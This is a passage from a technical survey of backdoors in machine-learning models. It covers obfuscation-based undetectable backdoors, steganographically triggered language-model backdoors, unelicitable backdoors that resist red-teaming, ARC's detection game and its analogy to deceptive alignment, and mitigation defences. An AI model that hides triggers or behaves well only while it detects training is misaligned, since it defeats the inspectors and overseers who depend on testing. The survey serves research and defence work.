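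Kalavasis and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for the trainer to build the check around a logical formula and use its solution as the trigger. Finding solutions is NP-hard in general, but this only means that no fast algorithm is likely to solve every formula. Any particular formula with a solution has a trivial detector, one with the solution built in. The trainer therefore needs random puzzles that are almost always hard, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

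A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature fit in a 224 × 224 colour image by using the lowest binary digit of 640 of its numbers, or 0.4% of the total. The bank's five-field loan form is too small to hold them, because each field would need 128 extra binary digits and a standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant ones.

### The proof of undetectability

The proof starts with the backdoored circuit and turns it into the clean one in two changes, neither of which an efficient inspector can notice:

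1. **Replace G(s) with 256 truly random bits.** If a detector reacted to this change, anyone could use it to break the generator. They would put the string they wanted to test into the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the detector.
2. **Remove the trigger check.** There are 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise the check fails on every input, whatever the signature, and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one. By the iO guarantee, their obfuscated versions look alike.

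A detector's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages in detecting each of the two changes, and both are negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks can't help the detector, because anyone can do this without knowing a secret.

To illustrate the second change, suppose a generator maps the two-bit seeds 00, 01, 10 and 11 to 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. A trainer whose secret seed is 10 stores 0001. If the trainer stores a random four-bit string instead, that string matches one of the four outputs with probability 4/16, so three times out of four no seed works. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, the chance that some seed works is about 3 in 10³⁹.

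The argument has a gap, because iO makes obfuscated circuits indistinguishable only if the original circuits are the same size. The backdoored circuit contains a generator and a signature verifier, while the honest procedure in the paper obfuscates the clean circuit as it is. An obfuscated network's size could therefore reveal the backdoor. The honest trainer can fix this by adding useless gates until the clean circuit is just as large. These gates would be a small fraction of an image classifier's circuit, but honest trainers would need some reason to add them.

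### Turning the circuit back into a network

The obfuscated circuit works on bits, but the customer expects a network that accepts ordinary numbers. This raises the same problem as building a signature verifier from ReLU units, which can't reproduce sharp thresholds exactly. If an input number lies near a boundary where one of its binary digits changes, the circuit may receive a fractional value instead of a 0 or a 1.

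Kalavasis and colleagues handle this by running the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n numbers and taking the median of the results. Each of the n numbers can be too close to a boundary in at most one copy, so most copies give clean digits and the median stays within the range of their results. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the network would evaluate the obfuscated circuit 301,057 times.

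The conversion theorem assumes that the circuit's output changes little between neighbouring inputs. This holds for a smooth honest network but not for the backdoored circuit, where changing one digit of the seed or signature switches the trigger off. The proof that the trigger works uses the theorem anyway. Its conclusion still holds, because the activation procedure puts every number at the bottom edge of its rounding interval and the shifts are at most half an interval long. All but one of the shifted copies therefore have the right digits, so the median gives the attacker's answer.

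### Preventing customers from copying it

The 2024 construction is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties under natural training procedures. They had considered obfuscation but thought the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were too weak. The construction doesn't fully answer their question because it works only for training that ends with obfuscation.

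As in the 2022 backdoor, the signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. A customer who buys a doctored application can read the seed from its lowest digits, but would still have to forge a signature to doctor another one. Kalavasis and colleagues say this protection also depends on obfuscation, because without it an inspector could read the secret signing key in the network. This is a mistake. The verifier contains only the public key, so an inspector could see the backdoor without obfuscation but would still find it hard to copy.

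Taken literally, their definition also allows a trivial kind of copying. The network ignores digits beyond a certain precision, so a customer could change one of those digits in an old doctored input and submit the result as new. Treating inputs as equal when their relevant digits match would fix this.

A doctored application could still expose the backdoor to the bank. The bank could change the application's lowest digits one at a time and rerun the model after each change. Changing any of the 640 trigger digits would make the check fail and restore the honest decision, whereas an honest model should hardly ever react to such tiny changes. Such reactions would be strong evidence of tampering, though they wouldn't help the bank doctor other applications.

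### Whether honest trainers would obfuscate

The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one. If honest suppliers deliver ordinary networks, an inspector can immediately spot an obfuscated one. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the construction is inefficient and that its honest models are more contrived than those in their own construction. Bogdanov and colleagues' models also have to meet unusual conditions, but a random first layer is much closer to existing practice than a network made of obfuscated logic gates.

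Kalavasis and colleagues reply that firms have good reasons to obfuscate. A network's weights can reveal how the firm built it and sometimes parts of its training data. Many companies therefore keep their best models on their own servers and answer queries. With obfuscation, they could give customers the whole model without revealing its workings, and the customers would pay for the computing. They cite Microsoft Office as a precedent, since Microsoft distributes it as machine code without the source code.

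Firms could plausibly want obfuscation for these reasons, but that doesn't show they would use iO. The theorem doesn't apply to machine code, which is only hard to read. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether practical obfuscation methods could hide a similar backdoor. They also suggest that successful obfuscation would reveal no more than queries do, but Barak and colleagues proved that impossible in general. Under iO, the customer may still learn anything that every circuit of the same size and function would reveal.

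The customer also has reasons to refuse an obfuscated model. A bank that asks for the weights probably wants to inspect or fine-tune the model, which obfuscation would make much harder. The bank could instead require the firm to show an independent auditor the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. The auditor would rerun the obfuscator and check that the output matches the delivered network. A dishonest firm couldn't pass by showing the clean circuit, because obfuscation never changes what a circuit computes, and the delivered network gives different answers on triggered inputs. The lattice backdoor allows no equivalent check, because the trainer's random choices are already visible in the weights and look innocent.

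### Extending the backdoor to language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Kalavasis and colleagues call such a model backdoored if it contains an honest model f, a malicious model f̂, and a hidden switch between them. It behaves like f on ordinary prompts and like f̂ when the prompt carries a secret message that meets some condition.

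Text has no low-order digits in which to put the message, so the attacker needs steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. The paper assumes a pair of functions. The first, σ, takes a prompt x and a secret string m and returns an altered prompt, while the second, σ⁻¹, recovers m from it:

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every x and m.

The backdoored model applies σ⁻¹ to each prompt and runs the same generator check as before on the result. If the hidden string is the secret seed, the model runs f̂ instead. The trainer then obfuscates the whole model, and the proof of undetectability is the same as for classifiers.

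The definition does not require the altered prompt to look natural and keep its meaning, which is the most important property of good steganography. A function that deletes the user's prompt and writes the secret string in its place would satisfy the formula. Kalavasis and colleagues say the hidden message leaves the prompt's apparent meaning unchanged, but they treat building a function that does this as outside the paper's scope.

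Their example uses spelling mistakes. Each suitable word carries one bit: the correct spelling stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 such words, about 64 of them misspelt, which a reader would surely notice. Choosing between synonyms would be less conspicuous, and the changes could be spread more thinly through a long document. They acknowledge that a defender could use another language model to correct typos before the prompt reaches the main one, but they expect that attackers could adapt.

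The language-model version also omits the signature. In an image, the trainer can sign the higher digits and store the signature in the lower ones, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. Storing a 512-bit signature as typos would add another 256 mistakes on average. Without a signature, anyone who obtains one triggered prompt and knows the encoding can extract the seed and use it in any other prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open even the definition of non-replicability for language models.

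The equal-size condition is also more demanding here. If the trainer includes a complete second model, the honest circuit needs enough useless gates to roughly double its size. It would need far fewer if the malicious model shared most of its parts with the honest one, for example if the trigger only added a hidden instruction to the prompt.

Language models also write one token at a time and read their own output as they go, which adds another complication. The theorem guarantees the malicious model's behaviour only for a prompt from which σ⁻¹ recovers the seed. If the new tokens disturb the hidden message, the output reverts to the honest model's partway through the answer. The trainer would have to design σ⁻¹ to ignore those tokens.

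### Backdoors that inspectors can see but not trigger

A backdoor can be useful to an attacker even if inspectors might find it. Safety testers often red-team a language model, which means searching for prompts that make it misbehave. If they can't trigger the backdoor, they can't observe what it does, and the model may pass. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, call a backdoor unelicitable if a defender can't trigger it even with full access to the weights.

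Unelicitability differs from undetectability, which concerns whether an inspector can tell that a backdoor exists. For example, the 2022 signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because inspectors can see its verifier, but it is unelicitable because they can't forge a signature.

A password check is a simple way to get the same effect in a language model. The model hashes part of the prompt and compares the result with a stored value. An inspector who finds the stored value can't work out the password from it if the password is too long to guess. Gradient-based searches don't help either, because an almost correct prompt produces a completely different hash, which gives no sign of progress.

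An inspector who can edit the model could get past a password check by forcing the comparison to report a match, then observing the model's behaviour. To prevent this, the attacker can encrypt the instructions for the harmful behaviour and use the password as the decryption key. Bypassing the check would then produce only gibberish.

Draguns and colleagues hide backdoors in language models by building cryptographic circuits from the components of a transformer, the standard architecture for these models. They argue that neither automated red-teaming nor certain formal verification methods can reveal the hidden behaviour before the model is in use. In their experiments, the backdoors withstood state-of-the-art mitigation methods, but these results cover only the methods the team tried. The stronger claim, that no efficient search will find the trigger, depends on the cryptography and on whether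 the transformer implements it correctly.

They acknowledge that the backdoors are not fully undetectable to someone with the weights, but report that they can be harder to detect than some earlier designs. The circuits need weights that carry out exact operations on bits, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. An inspector who recognises such a circuit could delete it or reject the model without learning the password. Obfuscation could in theory hide the circuit too, but only in a model that honest suppliers would also obfuscate.

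## A detection game that the defender can sometimes win

The inspectors in earlier sections had to judge a whole model without knowing which inputs might trigger a backdoor. A bank could instead check each loan application as it arrives, asking only whether that application triggers a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) formalize this task as a game and work out when the defender can win. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

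Having the input helps because finding a trigger can be extremely hard. One common kind of trigger is a small patch of fixed pixels that forces the same answer whatever the rest of the image shows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. This is a worst-case result, so some networks may be much easier to check.

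### The rules

Every function in the game comes from a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited size, and maps each n-bit string to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The referee draws a random input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
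4. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the defender gets f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender gets f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins on heads and rejecting wins on tails.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If the attacker can't find an f* that obeys the rules, the defender wins by default when the coin lands tails. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

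### Why chance picks the trigger

The rules make the attacker commit to f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the attacker could make f a model that approves only applicant x*, and f* a model that approves only some other random applicant. The two would disagree on only two inputs. On either heads or tails, the defender would see a model that approves one random applicant, together with an unrelated application. Even unlimited computing power couldn't raise the defender's win rate above 50%, because the attacker would have removed an exception for x* instead of adding one.

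With a backdoor key, Snoogle can alter any customer's application to suit a model it has already delivered. The attacker in this game instead leaves the input alone and alters the model to suit one randomly chosen applicant. An f* built before the input is drawn would almost never work, since it disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of random inputs. The game therefore doesn't cover the signature and lattice backdoors, whose altered inputs practically never occur in natural data. A defence that wins the game might also catch those inputs, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

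### VC dimension

How well an unlimited defender can do depends almost entirely on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class gives exactly those labels.

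The class of rules that approve exactly the incomes between two limits has VC dimension 2. For any two different incomes, such a rule can approve both, neither, or either one alone. But with three incomes, no such rule can approve the lowest and the highest while refusing the middle one.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or is ½ if guessing does better. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

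The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and chooses the d − 1 labels by coin flips. If the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, the attacker flips its label. The new labels look just as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess and loses half of those rounds.

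### Retraining and voting

The winning defence tries to work out what the original function would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the given function's answers.
2. Using only these examples, predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote differs from the given function's answer.

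The sample has to be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it usually misses the few inputs on which f and f* disagree. A sample of this size includes any of them at most a fifth of the time, and the vote makes those samples harmless. In the example above, each round uses 200,000 inputs. With that many, a prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 errs at most 0.5% of the time.

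Rarity hides a backdoor from accuracy tests, but in this game it helps the defender. The smaller ε is, the more examples the defender can use without running into the backdoor.

A defense with a 98.5% win rate would still be hard to use in practice, because the game makes triggers as common as ordinary inputs. In this example, the proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary inputs, so a bank with one trigger among a million applications might have to investigate 10,000 ordinary ones to catch it.

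### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but any fast learning algorithm can replace it. The standard definition of fast learning is Leslie Valiant's from 1984, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains, a PAC learner sees random labelled examples of an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. (This ε measures the learner's error, whereas the one in the game limits the attacker.)

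Rules that require several conditions at once, such as "employed and not bankrupt", are one class with an efficient PAC learner. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes any that an approved applicant fails to meet.

If a class has a polynomial-time PAC learner, the retraining defence also runs in polynomial time, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

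The converse is false, at least if functions can use an enormous table of random bits. If each function reads its own part of the table, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. But no efficient learner can predict the random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table, which would make the functions fast to compute. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and suggest Boolean formulas as a candidate.

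### How obfuscation defeats the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns each input a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key K. The attacker can "puncture" K at x*. The punctured key gives the right bit everywhere else, but someone who has only this key can't tell the bit at x* from a coin flip.

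The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the key K. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and has the wrong bit for x* hard-coded.

To show that these look alike, the proof compares both with a third circuit, which uses the punctured key but has the right bit for x* written in. It computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit, and without K nobody can efficiently tell which value is right. (The attacker pads the circuit for f so that the two are the same size, as iO requires.)

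Since f and f* disagree on just one of 2ⁿ inputs, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit. But f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which has no practical use as a classifier, so the theorem leaves open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits that do something useful.

The attacker must also write the function into the model directly, so Kaneko's result on poisoned labels rules out the attack for someone who can only supply training labels.

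Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find triggers rather than start with labelled examples of them. Each trigger required up to ten strings to appear together. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them using the backdoored model's responses. For up to eight strings, the defender could reconstruct the rule with at most about three times as many examples as a defender with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was easier than it might be in practice, because it looked for inputs that produced the attacker's chosen response, which a real defender might not know.

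### One altered leaf

For decision trees, the defender has a much faster defence than retraining. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers, ending at a leaf that contains the decision. Suppose a loan form has 20 yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is equally likely. The original tree uses two questions on every path, so it has four leaves, each reached by a quarter of all applications.

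The attacker now has to change the decision for one random applicant. Changing the label on that applicant's leaf would change a quarter of all decisions, which breaks the rules if ε is one in a million. The attacker can instead replace the leaf with a chain of the 18 remaining questions and change the decision only for someone who gives the same answers as the applicant. The altered leaf covers one application in 1,048,576, and the tree grows from 4 leaves to 22.

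The defender counts the questions on the applicant's path. If trees may have at most 22 leaves and the defender accepts a 5% error rate, it rejects any applicant whose path has nine or more questions. Each leaf that deep covers at most 1/512 of applications, so a clean tree with 22 leaves would trigger a false alarm at most 4.3% of the time. The altered leaf is 20 questions deep, so the defender catches it.

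The attacker can't avoid this by choosing different questions. Anyone who matches the trigger on every question along the trigger's paths through both trees also gets the changed decision. For this to affect at most one applicant in a million, the two paths together must include about 20 different questions. A random applicant rarely has a long path in the original tree, so the path in the backdoored tree must be long. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick someone on a deep leaf of the original tree and remove that leaf.

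This check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Learning a tree from random examples is much slower. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites a 1989 algorithm that takes time n^O(log s) for trees with s leaves, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm even for uniformly random inputs. A defender could still retrain in polynomial time, because they have the tree and can query it on any input, and fast learning algorithms exist for that case. But the proof of the depth check assumes uniformly random answers, and real loan applications are far from uniform.

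Christiano and colleagues call the depth check "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reached its answer. They would like similar defences for other classes, but the obvious generalisation fails. For a Boolean formula, one might look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Their colleague Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four inputs, it is

((x₁ ∨ x₂x₄)x₂ ∨ x₃x₄)x₃,

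where ∨ means "or" and multiplication means "and". It gives the same answers as x₃x₄ except on the input 1110. Versions with hundreds of inputs also differ from a simple formula on just one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender might have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

### What this means for neural networks

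The results for both unlimited and efficient defenders apply to neural networks in principle. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion to the paper, notes that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so retraining could work given enough time. It also notes that Boolean circuits are about as expressive as networks, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network if iO exists.

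The guarantee for retraining is impractical for networks of realistic size. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters. If d is that large, guaranteeing a 99% win rate requires ε below about 6 in 100 billion, and each round of retraining needs about 3.5 billion labelled images. The proof also requires more than a thousand rounds. Real networks learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and ARC expects the defence to benefit from this, but the theorem would not then guarantee how often the defence works.

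An appendix to the 2024 paper describes an alternative that requires less computation. The defender picks one random function close to the given one and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. For a network, the defender might approximate this by adding random noise to the weights, but the paper reports no experiments with either method.

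Separate evidence suggests that computing after an input arrives can help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies an honest trainer whose opponent sends misleading inputs. Under several cryptographic assumptions, it constructs a task for which attackers can fool every fixed model below a certain size. But a defender who does extra computation on each batch of inputs can resist attackers with far more computing power, and this extra computation takes only about the square root of the training budget. The task is artificial and involves no planted backdoor, so the result doesn't settle whether trained networks have an efficient defence in the detection game.

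### A model that behaves well until a rare cue

Christiano and colleagues designed the game with deceptive alignment in mind. This is the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of being in training, and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. In the short talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that current training methods improve average behaviour on the training inputs but give no good guarantees for the worst case. In the analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input that reveals that training is over.

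Nobody plants this backdoor, so the training process takes the attacker's place. ARC argues that one condition for a successful defence probably holds, because training would have corrected a deceptive model that misbehaved on much more than 1/d of its training inputs. This argument assumes roughly as many training examples as parameters.

The assumption of a random trigger fits a deceptive model much less well, because such a model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation. The retraining defence depends on random samples missing the trigger. Retraining on ordinary inputs would also repeat the process that produced the deception, so the new models might be deceptive too. ARC therefore doubts this defence would work against deceptive models, and has more hope for mechanistic defences that could detect a model working out whether it is in training.

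ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the iO attack. But researchers still struggle to understand trained networks, which are obfuscated in an informal sense. Hilton sees a "silver lining" in the attack's dependence on a secret key K. A defender who had K could compute the right bit for any input and compare it with the model's answer. Developers of a deceptive model would be in a somewhat similar position, because they can observe the whole training process, not just its result.

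ARC has since built its plans around this idea. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it to a network, then use that record to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically. Work on flagging individual outputs that a model produced for the wrong reasons is "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has stated the goal as a precise conjecture. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on estimating a network's average output without running it. The method is more accurate than sampling, but only for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

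## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The defender in the detection game could only accept or reject each input. A bank might prefer to process every loan application and make sure the answer is right. This approach, called mitigation, makes a model's answers safe without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. It is like washing your hands, because that removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. In the simplest methods, a small program sends the model altered versions of each application, never the original, and combines the answers.

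### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such program, the smoothing defence mentioned earlier, in 2022. If h is the model, with outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model h̃(x) is the average of h(x + t) over random Gaussian noise vectors t whose coordinates have standard deviation σ. Their theorem has two halves:

- Robustness: for any two inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖.
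- Accuracy: smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. Here d is the number of coordinates, and L is the most that the right answer can change per unit of distance.

The first half assumes nothing about how the model behaves between −1 and 1, which matters because a dishonest trainer may have designed it to defeat the defence. Smoothing at x and at y queries the model in two clouds of points. If x and y are much closer together than σ, the clouds almost coincide, so both averages use nearly the same answers. The trainer can choose any answers in the small part where the clouds differ, but this can't move the average far. (The published proof uses an inequality between squared distances that fails for some noise vectors. The standard formula for the overlap of two Gaussian clouds proves the same result with 0.8 in place of e√2, which is about 3.8.)

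The second half depends on the task. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, and the right answer may change by L times that distance. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Its proof sets the right answer to zero outside that region, so the bound can fail unless the right answer fades smoothly to zero at the edge. For example, if the right answer is 1 throughout an interval, L is zero, but noise pushes inputs near the ends out of the interval and lowers the average. The paper also mentions a version for random bit strings, which avoids this problem because flipping random bits of a random string gives another random string.

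The bank can skip the second half and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own held-out data. The robustness half holds whatever that accuracy is. By the paper's sampling bound, about 1,060 queries are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, and about 106,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. Neither number depends on the size of the input.

### How much the guarantee covers

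In the paper's example, the model's average error is at most ε, L is at most 1/d^(3/4), and the defender sets σ to εd^(1/4). The smoothed model's error is then at most 3ε, and its output changes by at most ¼ when the input moves by up to εd^(1/4)/(4√2e).

With a hundred million coordinates and ε = 0.1, σ is 10 and the error bound is 0.3, but the protected distance is only about 0.65. Changing one bit from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one flipped bit. The paper describes this choice as protecting against a number of flips on the order of √d, which would be 10,000 here, but at this ε the constant factor is about 1/24,000. The sharper constant of 0.8 raises the protected distance to about 3.1, which covers nine flips. The guarantee becomes useful only for much larger inputs.

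*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, explains a more practical guarantee that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave in 2019. The defender takes a majority vote over the noisy copies. If a share p of all possible copies gives the winning answer, no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. With σ = 0.5, this distance is 1.16 when 99% of the copies agree, but only 0.13 when 60% do.

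### The contest over σ

To disable a backdoor, the bank needs a noise level σ well above the size of the change that the backdoor uses, but the bank doesn't know that size. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use larger changes or an error-corrected signature. The bank could choose σ after delivery and keep it secret, but too much noise ruins the model's accuracy, and Snoogle can estimate how much the model can tolerate. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that the defender can detect larger changes by other means.

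The lattice backdoor defeats smoothing at every σ. Adding its key flips the model's decision on practically every input, including the noisy copies of x. The average at x + key is therefore almost exactly the negative of the average at x, so the majority vote flips too. The robustness bound still holds, but when σ is much larger than the key, it forces both averages close to zero. The model then approves and refuses the noisy copies of any application almost equally often.

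Smoothing also fails if the attacker wants to help one particular customer. Snoogle could make the model approve every application within some distance of a friend's. Nearly all the noisy copies of the friend's application would land in that region, and the 2019 guarantee would certify a wrong answer as stable. With many coordinates, such a region can contain so few natural inputs that the model's measured accuracy doesn't change.

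### Asking about random inputs instead

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) query the model on inputs from across the data distribution rather than from one neighbourhood. An accurate model answers nearly all of these correctly. The method needs tasks where the correct answer for any input can be computed from the correct answers for a few random inputs, a property called random self-reducibility. Computer scientists were using this property to correct faulty programs by 1990.

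The simplest example is a linear function over bits. Suppose the right answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding two strings bit by bit, modulo 2, adds their answers too, so for any string r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) (modulo 2).

Suppose positions 1, 3 and 4 count. For x = 1011, all three bits are 1, so the right answer is their sum modulo 2, which is 1. If r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. The answer is 0 for x + r and 1 for r, and 0 − 1 is 1 modulo 2, which matches the right answer for x.

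Suppose a backdoored model is wrong on 1% of all strings, including x. The defender draws r at random and queries the model on x + r and on r. Each string, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the model is wrong on it with probability 1%, and the estimate fails at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats this 15 times with fresh random strings and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below 2 in ten billion. This holds for every x, because the trainer had to choose the model's errors before the defender drew r.

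Each query has to be random over the whole input space. Alam and Saalmann illustrate the idea with a faulty calculator. To find x + y, you pick a random r, compute (x + r) + (y − r) on the calculator, and repeat with a new r. This corrects occasional errors, but a malicious calculator could defeat it because every query has the same right answer as the original sum. If x + y = 7, a calculator that is wrong exactly when the answer is 7 would get every query wrong.

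The bank could also ignore the supplier's model and train its own, but it may learn much less from a set of examples than from a model it can query on inputs of its choice. For example, it is easy to find which positions in a long string determine its label by querying a mostly accurate model. Finding them from random examples is believed to be infeasible if some of the labels are wrong, and some cryptography relies on this.

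### What counts as removal

The bank never finds out whether there was a backdoor, so it needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on knowing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require that the cleaned model be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. A dishonest supplier then gains nothing by planting a backdoor, because the bank ends up with essentially the same model it would have had from an honest supplier.

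These methods need two conditions. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The right answers must also be close to a function of a known type, which the bank generally has to take on trust. The methods are useful only if they take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard the supplied model and train its own.

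The detection game used a randomly chosen trigger. Here, nature determines the correct answers, and the attacker chooses the input. The oblivious defence therefore covers inputs that a key-holder has altered, for example by adding a signature, provided that the task meets the conditions.

### Rebuilding a model from its parities

The 2024 paper's first result produces a complete clean model. It applies to inputs that are strings of n independent random bits, written as +1 and −1. A parity is the product of the bits in some set of positions, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

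½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. For the majority vote, τ is ½. Short decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are also Fourier-heavy. If the outputs are +1 or −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have nonzero weight.

The defence has three steps:

1. Query the supplied model to find every parity that has a large weight in it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography, does this without going through all 2ⁿ parities.
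2. Discard the model's weights, and estimate new ones from labelled examples that the bank trusts.
3. Output the weighted sum of the listed parities.

A dishonest trainer can influence the result only through the list, and the accuracy condition fixes the list. The supplied model and the Fourier-heavy function are both so close to the right answers that no parity's weight differs between them by more than τ/3. Every parity that belongs on the list therefore has weight at least 2τ/3 in the supplied model, and every other parity has at most τ/3. The first step keeps every parity above 2τ/3 and none below τ/2, so with overwhelming probability it returns the same list for every accurate model. The trainer's remaining influence is negligible, even to an observer with unlimited computing power.

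The defence can take much less computation than learning the function from scratch. Functions whose parities each involve at most log₂ n bits have τ of at least 2/n, so the defence runs in polynomial time for them. The best known method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or around 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists.

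The accuracy condition is very strict. For yes-or-no answers, the supplied model and the Fourier-heavy function may each be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. Even the largest possible τ, which is 1, allows only 0.7% errors, so the bank's 95% accurate loan classifier could never qualify. For the majority vote of three bits, the limit is 0.17%. For 1,000 bits and τ = 2/n, it is one error in 36 million. Better constants might relax these limits somewhat, but the paper shows that this technique fails once the average squared error reaches τ².

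### Correcting one answer at a time

The other results correct the answer to a single input, called x* here, without building a new model. They extend a method for polynomials in exact arithmetic modulo a prime, which Alam and Saalmann describe. To find the value of a degree-2 polynomial at x*, the defender picks a random direction b and queries the model at x* + b, x* + 2b and x* + 3b. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. Along the line, the polynomial has only one variable, and its values satisfy

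p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

Three correct answers therefore give the value at x*. A polynomial of degree k needs k + 1 queries. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs, all the answers are right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the final answer reliable.

Real-valued data cause a difficulty, because inputs come from a bounded region such as a ball. The point x* + 3b may lie outside the region, and the model's accuracy guarantees nothing there. For linear functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose the points differently:

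1. Pick a point x at random from the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
3. Pick a second point x′ on this line, at distance r from x* with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹.
4. Draw a straight line through the model's answers at x and x′, and read off its value at x*.
5. Repeat many times, discard pairs of points that are too close together, and take the median.

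The density in step 3 makes x′ uniformly random over the region, just like x. Picking x′ evenly along the line would not make it uniform. If the region is a ball in 100 dimensions with x* at its centre, half of the evenly picked points would fall in the inner ball of half the radius, which contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. A dishonest trainer could corrupt the model's outputs throughout that inner ball without affecting its measured accuracy.

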